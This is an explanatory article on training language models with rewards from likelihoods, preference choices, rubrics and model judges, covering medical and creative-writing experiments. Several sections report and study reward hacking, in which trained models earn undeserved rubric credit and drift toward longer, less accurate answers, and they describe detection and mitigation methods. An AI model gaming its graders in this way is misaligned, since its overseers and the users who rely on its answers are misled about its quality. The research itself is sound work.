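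Multiplying token probabilities causes more trouble as answers get longer. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73, but a 300-token answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Every attempt then receives a reward close to zero. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* when they trained models on mathematical proofs and other long answers, where VeriFree's reward produced no progress.

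Taking the logarithm solves the numerical problem by turning that tiny probability into about −32, so that slightly better reasoning earns a noticeably higher reward. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same logarithm to rank attempts that a right-or-wrong grader would score equally. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the logarithmic reward worked on both short and long answers, but on long ones it only matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers. The model's reasoning also shrank to almost nothing, and incentives to keep it longer made the results worse.

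### Choosing between a better and a worse answer

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu changed the task instead of the grader. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing datasets that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. The model sees the prompt and both answers in random order, reasons about them and picks the better one. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches the dataset's label and 0 if it doesn't.

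The café question needs an open-ended version for this, such as "Should the café keep the new price?" One answer is that the café's profit has probably risen, because weekly revenue is still $800 but it now makes 40 fewer cups. The other is the mistaken claim that revenue must have risen, because an elasticity of −0.8 means that customers respond only weakly to the price. If the dataset prefers the first answer, the model earns a reward for choosing it. A program can check the choice instantly, but a blind guess will be right half the time.

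Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary RL, in which a learned reward model scores the model's answers. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, their method raised the average over seven open-ended benchmarks by 3.29 points, from 37.5 to 40.8. The gain was 2.30 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and only 0.50 for a model not trained in long reasoning. The averages combine benchmarks with different scales, and nearly half of the 3.29 points come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Tests of this kind rely heavily on model judges, which tend to score longer answers higher, but Zhang and colleagues found that their model's answers were about as long as those of the model trained with ordinary RL.

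The multiple-choice questions train the model to judge writing, and any improvement they bring to its own writing has to carry over from that practice. When the team trained only on these questions, the model's responses became very short, so they added some ordinary RL with the reward model, on a small sample of prompts and with a low weight. The final model therefore had some direct practice at writing, and the published scores don't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the multiple-choice training.

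Another experiment suggests that reasoning about the choice does help. The team trained a model on the same pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely but doesn't ask the model to explain the difference. The average rose only from 32.7 to 33.8. But this run also lacked the added writing practice, so the missing reasoning may not be why the gain was small.

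### When there is no trusted answer

All of these methods need someone to supply a trustworthy answer first. The café question shows how easily an answer key can be too narrow. The midpoint answer, an elasticity of −1, correctly implies that revenue stayed the same, so it is at least as useful as the key's −0.8. But a model grader that follows the key would probably reject it, and VeriFree would make the reasoning behind it less likely. If the labels in a preference dataset are wrong, Baidu's method also rewards the wrong choice.

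A better answer key could fix that question, but not a question that has many different good answers. One café owner may want the highest profit and another a full room, so two advisers could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. VeriFree would reward reasoning that leads to one particular piece of advice. A preference label would record which of two answers somebody preferred, but not whether a third would have been better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that without a reference, a reward model cannot distinguish a plausible invented step from a valid one from the text alone. It describes rubrics as one way to grade open-ended answers.

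Other questions have no known answer yet. For example, an economist can estimate how many cups the café would sell at $7, but a model trained to match that estimate would learn the economist's mistakes along with the method.

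## Rubrics and model judges as the source of reward

The café owner's question about keeping the higher price has too many good answers to list in an answer key, but a grader can still check whether the advice gets the sales figures right, counts the savings from making fewer cups, and asks whether the owner cares more about profit or a full room. A list of such criteria is called a rubric. A language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric, is called a model judge.

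Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers, who first used them to test models and now also use them to supply rewards in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality into criteria. A judge may score a few broad dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, or answer a separate yes-or-no question about every small requirement.

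### Turning criteria into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used yes-or-no criteria to train models in medicine and science. They work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Their method starts with a question and a reference answer. A strong language model reads both and writes the criteria, on average 7.5 per question, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets. If *c* is 1 for a criterion that the attempt meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and *w* is the weight of the criterion, then:

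reward = (sum of *w* × *c* over all criteria) / (sum of *w* over all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An attempt earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding it. GRPO then compares the rewards of 16 attempts at the same question, as it does in mathematics. If the rubric's only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula gives the usual reward of 1 or 0.

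One of the training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

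The table scores two invented answers. The brief one calculates 780 mEq and recommends 150 mEq, but doesn't explain the reduction or mention the blood values. The detailed one discusses every measurement and warns against overcorrection, then recommends the full 780 mEq anyway.

| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Brief, safe answer | Detailed, full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
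| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says the base deficit calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning its risks | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
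| **Weight earned, out of 5.3** | | | **3.6** | **2.9** |
| **Reward** | | | **0.68** | **0.55** |

The instructions for writing these rubrics describe essential criteria as ones whose omission makes an answer invalid, but in a weighted sum, missing one only lowers the score. The detailed answer recommends about five times the reference dose and still earns 0.55. The judge might also mistakenly give it credit for the fourth criterion because it includes the calculation, even though it omits the reduction. Both answers would then earn 0.68, and the reward would not favor the safe dose.

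Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with one overall score from 1 to 10, which the judge gives the attempt after reading the whole rubric. In principle, a dangerous dose can then outweigh everything else, but nobody can see exactly how the judge reached its score.

### HealthBench, and what the training achieved

To measure progress in medicine, the team used HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that the physicians came from 60 countries. HealthBench also adds up points, so strengths in one part of an answer can make up for failures in another.

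OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading, and it agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts and found that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two graders. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The paper concludes that supplying the missing context could reduce disagreement, though its absence explains only about 3% of the variation.

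GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians is 0.709 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, because physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and obtained 0.707.

In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. As a baseline, they trained other copies with a judge that gave an overall score without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count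 as 30%.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the improvement. The team trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
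| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and a rubric based on one added 12.0. Part of the benefit therefore comes from expert knowledge, which someone still has to supply, but a model can turn that knowledge into criteria about as well as physicians can. The weights seem to matter little, since in another comparison rubrics without category labels scored 38.8% and complete ones 37.2%.

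GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so some of the gains on that test may consist of habits that this particular model rewards. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its questions have definite answers.

High rubric scores also need careful interpretation outside training. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 built for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases about clinicians' own questions, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the scores are adjusted for length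 because it can sway automated graders. The result shows that the model's answers covered more of what physicians had listed in the rubrics, but it doesn't show that patients would do better by following those answers.

### Why reward and quality separate

A rubric measures quality imperfectly. As with other imperfect graders, exploiting shortcuts can become the main way a model raises its score once it has stopped making ordinary mistakes. For example, if thousands of rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a model can meet that requirement by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains.

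Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023 for reward models trained on people's preferences. As training against such a model continued, a more trustworthy measure of quality rose and then fell. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to a hard subset of HealthBench.

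At first both scores rose. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell nearly 22 points from its peak by step 600. Strictness alone can't explain why the stronger judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. The decline didn't show up in the reward on the training questions, which averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science over the last 200 steps.

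*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the undeserved points come from. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much of the credit the model earned on newly met criteria was rejected by all three outside judges.

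| Judge used in training | Field | Agreement with the outside judges before training | New credit that all three outside judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The difference between the last two columns shows that training amplifies a judge's errors. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. But RL reinforces whatever earns credit, so the errors made up a much larger share of what the model learned. The damage also showed in HealthBench scores, which peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge and lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, but were still improving at the end with the stronger judge.

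Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements. An example would be crediting the full-dose answer for its calculation despite the missing reduction. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the precise claim.

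### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Using a stronger judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside models compare answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. The outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

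A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was true or the answer avoided something undesirable. Rubric writers can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every false or irrelevant sentence that a model might add. Over training, the answers grew much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

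These results are limited because the outside judges are also language models, and the researchers had enough compute for only one training run in each setting. The link between one-sided rubrics and worse answers is also only a correlation. Still, the three judges preferred the shorter originals when they had no rubric, even though model judges usually favour longer answers.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the blind spot by taking answers to questions from medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and having a model insert one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubric scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about as well as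 the safe original.

The judges caught errors best when a criterion named the fact in question. In another test, Farrow and colleagues paired correct answers with false ones and removed all the criteria that checked specific facts. The share of ties among the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Training on rubrics therefore protects mainly against errors that the rubric's writer foresaw.

### What researchers have added

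The most basic improvement is to write criteria for each question. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with a fixed list of general virtues, such as correctness and concision, did worse than one trained with criteria specific to each question. Specific criteria also make grading easier. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a judge with a detailed rubric correlated at 0.54 with human scores, and those from a judge without one at 0.26, although only two physicians took part. Farrow and colleagues found that weak and strong judges performed more alike as rubrics became more specific, because the judge needed less medical knowledge.

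Criteria can also change during training, so that the model can't rely on the same shortcut at every step. Some methods compare pairs of the model's answers and write new criteria as its weaknesses change. Yang and colleagues use a simpler method that ignores a random share of each rubric at every step. It leaves out the same criteria for all attempts at a question, so that the attempts are compared fairly. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores and their averages over steps 400 to 600.

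| Model size and field | Peak, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Late average, about half the criteria ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

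Randomly omitting criteria slowed the decline in five of the six cases. It works less well when two criteria are nearly the same. If the program drops each one independently half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time, so a shortcut that satisfies them usually still earns reward. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

In every row, however, the peak with the full rubric is higher than the late average with omission, so stopping training at that peak would have achieved more. The peak is hard to recognise because the training reward keeps rising and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much to run.

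Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less probable the same answers are without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the outside judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying detection under controlled conditions, in which researchers plant known biases in the judge and observe how the model learns to exploit them.

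Other additions are meant to catch errors that rubrics miss. A judge with access to search results can check claims that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues found that this caught some of the planted errors but also led the judge to object to the original answers. Adding criteria for known types of error had the same drawback, and it requires someone to predict the errors. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the final score, possibly because the model that wrote them was poor at predicting real mistakes.

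*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains a second model to look for errors. In the main example, one model writes a short biography and the other, the critic, picks the claim most likely to be wrong. A separate program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. Training improves both models, so the critic keeps up with the writer's changing mistakes.

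Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact took 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%. A learned reward model, which checks nothing, reached 72.3%. Training with the critic also did well in programming, where the critic proposes a test that the code might fail.

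This approach scores an answer by its weakest point rather than by a weighted sum of criteria. If the critic singled out the 780 mEq dose, the detailed answer would get no reward, however well it met the other criteria. But the method depends on an outside check that can settle whether the critic is right, such as an encyclopedia or a test that runs. No comparable check exists if the critic objects that a business plan underestimates a competitor.

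Developers can also combine rubrics with ordinary programs. PhysicianBench, a test that *InclusionMed* describes, has AI agents work through 100 cases in a simulated system of patient records. A program checks whether the records end up in the right state, and a rubric covers the agent's reasoning and notes. The agent succeeds only if it passes both parts. With a reward built this way, well-written notes could not make up for a wrong prescription, at least where the records show the mistake.

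### The "universal verifier" and the Olympiad

Press reports in 2025 described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a language model that grades another model's answers, consulting various sources to do so. The reports left the technical details unclear. The grader may have more computing power and more information than the model in training, which would let it judge answers better than that model could alone.

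A grader no stronger than the model might still help where good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit this difference, called the generation-verification gap, in fields without answer keys. But the press reports on OpenAI's grader contained no evidence that it worked in every field, although its nickname implies that it does.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires written proofs. The company said it had not used task-specific methods. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, presented the result as progress on tasks that are hard to verify, since a proof can run to several pages and take experts hours to grade.

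Sceptics replied that proofs are still far easier to check than most professional work. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and in principle a computer could check it once someone had translated it into Lean. Specialised systems had already done well on Olympiad problems, so success there doesn't require general ability. And even if the method is general in design, the company may have applied it to a large number of proofs, which would leave open how well it works on anything else.

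The objection narrows OpenAI's claim but doesn't refute it. The company's earlier models were much better at problems with numerical answers than at proofs. If a model judge supplied the reward for whole proofs, RL now works on at least some tasks where experts agree, but only after hours of work. Much professional work may be like this, such as checking whether a long contract covers a client's known risks.

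Two experienced executives could spend a week studying a memo on whether to enter a new market and still disagree about its quality, and the results a few years later might not settle the argument. A more powerful model judge could check the memo's figures and find gaps in its reasoning. But where the executives disagree because they have different views of what makes a strategy good, extra computing power would not resolve which view the judge should reward.

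## Writing as the test case

Readers can disagree about a story as deeply as executives disagree about a strategy, but the readers' disagreement is much easier to measure. Researchers can show many people the same two passages and count how often they choose the same one. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using literary passages of up to 450 words. Each pair had one passage written by a language model and one by a trained writer. The readers were 28 experts from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and 516 members of the public with a college education.

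The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. When readers judged which passage was better written, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. If both passages are equally likely to be chosen, two experts would agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%, compared with 50% by chance. Experts agreed more (0.58) on the narrower question of which passage better captured a particular author's style.

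The two groups also look for different things. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examined the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. Experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) also found a group, mostly lay readers, who cared most about readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. A program can measure most of those features, so a model can learn to produce them without telling a better story.

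Originality is even harder to put into a rubric. Fresh ideas can be a criterion, but a grader that reads one story at a time can't tell whether the model has used the same surprising ending in a thousand other attempts. The grader would reward that ending every time, and training would make it more common.

### What model judges reward

In a small experiment described in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used OpenAI's training service to teach o4-mini, a reasoning model, to write short jokes on given topics. Model judges scored each joke for relevance and humour, and the reward was the product of the two scores, with a penalty for length. Multiplying the scores stops an irrelevant joke from earning a high reward, but it also lets relevance make up for weak humour. If both scores run from 1 to 10, a joke with 10 for relevance and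 5 for humour earns 50, while a funnier one with 6 and 8 earns 48.

The model wrote a joke about AI rights in which a laptop convened a Kantian tribunal, "indicted my toaster for crimes against breakfast" and unionised the appliances. In a similar joke about machine ethics, an AI convened a UN tribunal, indicted its owner and unionised the toaster. Greenblatt thinks the jokes became lists of topical references because the judge scored such lists as highly relevant. He didn't find them very funny. When he wrote, the run was unfinished and the reward had risen only slightly, so some of these habits may come from o4-mini rather than the training.

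Much stronger judges also favour the wrong things. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper from Meta's research group FAIR, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section from each of a set of well-regarded research papers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of about the same length, then had both models judge the replacements against the originals. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a model-written rubric for the task, the replacement scored higher every time.

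The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A section that restated the whole paper therefore met more criteria than the original, whose author had left things out on purpose. If the originals are better, training a model to score well on these rubrics would make its writing worse.

### A model that judges its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues at Oxford and Microsoft presented *Rubric Curriculum RL* (RcRL) at a machine learning conference in 2026. The paper starts from the idea that a good story is easier to recognise than to write. The researchers define the generation-verification gap by comparing *G*, the average quality of a single story from the model, with *V*, the average quality of the story the same model picks as the best of *N* it has written.

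generation-verification gap = *V* − *G*

To test whether the gap exists in fiction, the researchers had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, write *N* stories for each prompt, compare every pair and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others they had set aside. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when *N* was two, and more often as *N* grew. An 8-billion-parameter model had a larger gap at every *N*.

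For two stories, the gap is the difference in their quality multiplied by the judge's accuracy minus 0.5. If the stories have qualities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the average quality of its choice is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a story picked at random. The gap is 0.04, or (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.7 − 0.5). It falls to zero if all the model's stories become equally good or if the judge can no longer rank them, and it becomes negative if the judge starts to prefer worse stories. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a small training step raises average quality in proportion to this gap.

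The test used GPT-5.2's verdict as the measure of true quality, so it shows only that a small model's choices tend to match a larger model's. Meta's experiment gives reason to doubt that the larger model's judgments match an expert's.

During RcRL training, the model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of its comparisons it wins. Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps it adds another, such as plot, character or tension, until there are 13, with originality last. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

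The table shows this calculation for four invented stories after step 200, when the third criterion has just been added. Each story is in three comparisons per criterion.

| Story | Follows the prompt (weight 1/4) | Plot (weight 1/4) | Character (weight 1/2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 wins | 3 wins | 0 wins | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 2 wins | 1 win | 2 wins | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| C | 1 win | 2 wins | 3 wins | 0.75 | +0.25 |
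| D | 0 wins | 0 wins | 1 win | 0.17 | −0.33 |

Story A wins every comparison on the two older criteria, but training does not reinforce it because its characters are the weakest. With equal weights, A and C would tie at 0.67. The average reward is 0.50 in any group, since every win for one story is a loss for another. If a judge scores stories separately, it may give all four 9 out of 10, and the model would learn nothing. Pairwise comparison avoids this, but the judge then has to choose between equally good stories, which adds noise. It also takes a lot of computation, because eight stories form 28 pairs and the judge has to compare each pair on every active criterion.

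When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion alone, the models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. RcRL therefore adds the next criterion after 100 steps.

When the model was trained with a fixed rubric and separate scores, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, its reward kept rising, but its win rate against its untrained version levelled off at 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps. With RcRL, the win rate was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 75%. The researchers also tested RcRL's two components separately and tried RcRL on medical questions from HealthBench. The last column covers a subset of HealthBench whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed.

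| Training method | Fiction: win rate against the untrained model | HealthBench: improvement | Confirmed criteria: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | – | – |
| Growing rubric, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparison (RcRL) | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |
| Separate rubric for each question | – | 13.5% | 10.5% |

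In fiction, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs, while in medicine nearly all of it came from the growing rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score a single medical answer on criteria such as whether it lists a drug's side effects, so comparing answers adds little. The order of the criteria hardly mattered. Three random orders produced win rates between 73.9% and 81.0% in fiction, which is evidence against the idea that a model must master plot before attempting originality.

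Three professionals with creative writing experience also preferred the trained model's stories. Each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs, and their agreement measured by kappa was 0.55.

The trained model won those comparisons against the original 4-billion-parameter model, however, not against a skilled writer. It didn't match larger models from the same family without the extra training. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it beat the 8-billion-parameter version 40% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter version 28% of the time, up from 12% and 2% for the original. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded stories individually on another benchmark, the trained model scored 40.0 out of 100 and the original 40.8, although the same judge preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons.

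RcRL preserved more variety than training with a fixed rubric. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is, ended at 93% of its initial value with RcRL and 73% with the fixed rubric. RcRL also made the model repeat phrases less, while the fixed rubric made it repeat them more and sometimes insert stray symbols into its stories.

These measures cover variety in words, so a model can score well on them and still keep its storytelling habits. The paper prints two stories about a diplomatic envoy on a distant colony, one written before training and one after. Both open with the sound of the envoy's boots and describe the colony as a mosaic. In both, an official's lips curl into a smile. One has the line "Understanding is a luxury", and the other has "Listening is a luxury here". The trained model's version has more detailed characters and settings, but it draws on the same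 stock of phrases.

### Judges trained on writers' choices

RcRL needs no human judgements, so it can't learn a taste that the original model lacks. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead first trains a separate judge to critique two pieces of writing and choose between them, then uses its choices as rewards for the writing model. The training program picks one of the writing model's attempts at random as the reference and gives each of the others +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not.

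With eight stories this takes seven comparisons instead of 28, but the rewards are cruder. Suppose the judge ranks the four stories in the table in order of their rewards. If the program happens to pick C as the reference, the other three all receive −1, and the model can't learn that B is better than D.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, used the same scoring method with a judge trained on professional opinion. Screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. They gave no reasons, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair and kept about 1,400 that reached the screenwriters' verdict whichever story came first. The team trained a model to imitate those analyses, then trained it with RL on further pairs, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. This in effect gave story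 judging an answer key, made up of the screenwriters' choices and supplemented by pairs on which several strong models agreed.

On 500 new pairs, the finished judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model, which gives each story a single score without any analysis, agreed 54.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The finished judge chose the better story only 37 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with a gap of 92 points for a good grader with an answer key.

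That was still enough to train on. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter story model, already trained on a large amount of fiction, improved when the new judge supplied its reward. Human evaluators compared the results on 300 new prompts.

| Trained story model compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before RL | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model after RL with a conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
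| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These results fit the earlier calculation that a noisy grader can still improve a model, as long as the grader's mistakes are not systematic. They also go further than RcRL's, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading commercial model in 2025. But Alibaba's model was specialised for continuing stories from an outline, and the comparison included no human writers.

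### Criteria learned from expert prose

Published books and papers already show what experts consider good writing, so nobody has to pay for new judgements. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta used such texts to fix the rubrics that had favoured the models. They took a passage by an accomplished writer, hid the continuation and had a model write its own. Another model then repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the expert's continuation would score higher than the first model's.

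The first trial of the process used only 52 sections from 13 research papers. On the papers held back for testing, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections. The revised rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the new rubrics, and the model soon exceeded the human score on them. The team learned a second set of rubrics by comparing human writing with the trained model's writing. On this set, the trained model scored 7.0, compared with 10.4 for the model before this training. Models can evidently exploit learned criteria like any others, so the team trained again with both sets and used a third only for testing.

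The table gives the results for three kinds of writing, with GPT-5.6 as the judge. The human originals score 10 by definition.

| Writer | Sections of research papers | Continuations of stories | Sections of Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
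| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The team selected rubrics on which humans outscored the commercial models, so the human lead over them is not a finding. The trained model outscored Claude partly because only the trained model had learned to satisfy these rubrics. In small blind tests, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. They criticised the untrained model for similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

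A rubric trained to tell human prose from model prose might detect traits unrelated to quality. Meta's team checked this by sorting human papers into three levels of quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middling ones by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37, which suggests that the rubrics measure something experts value.

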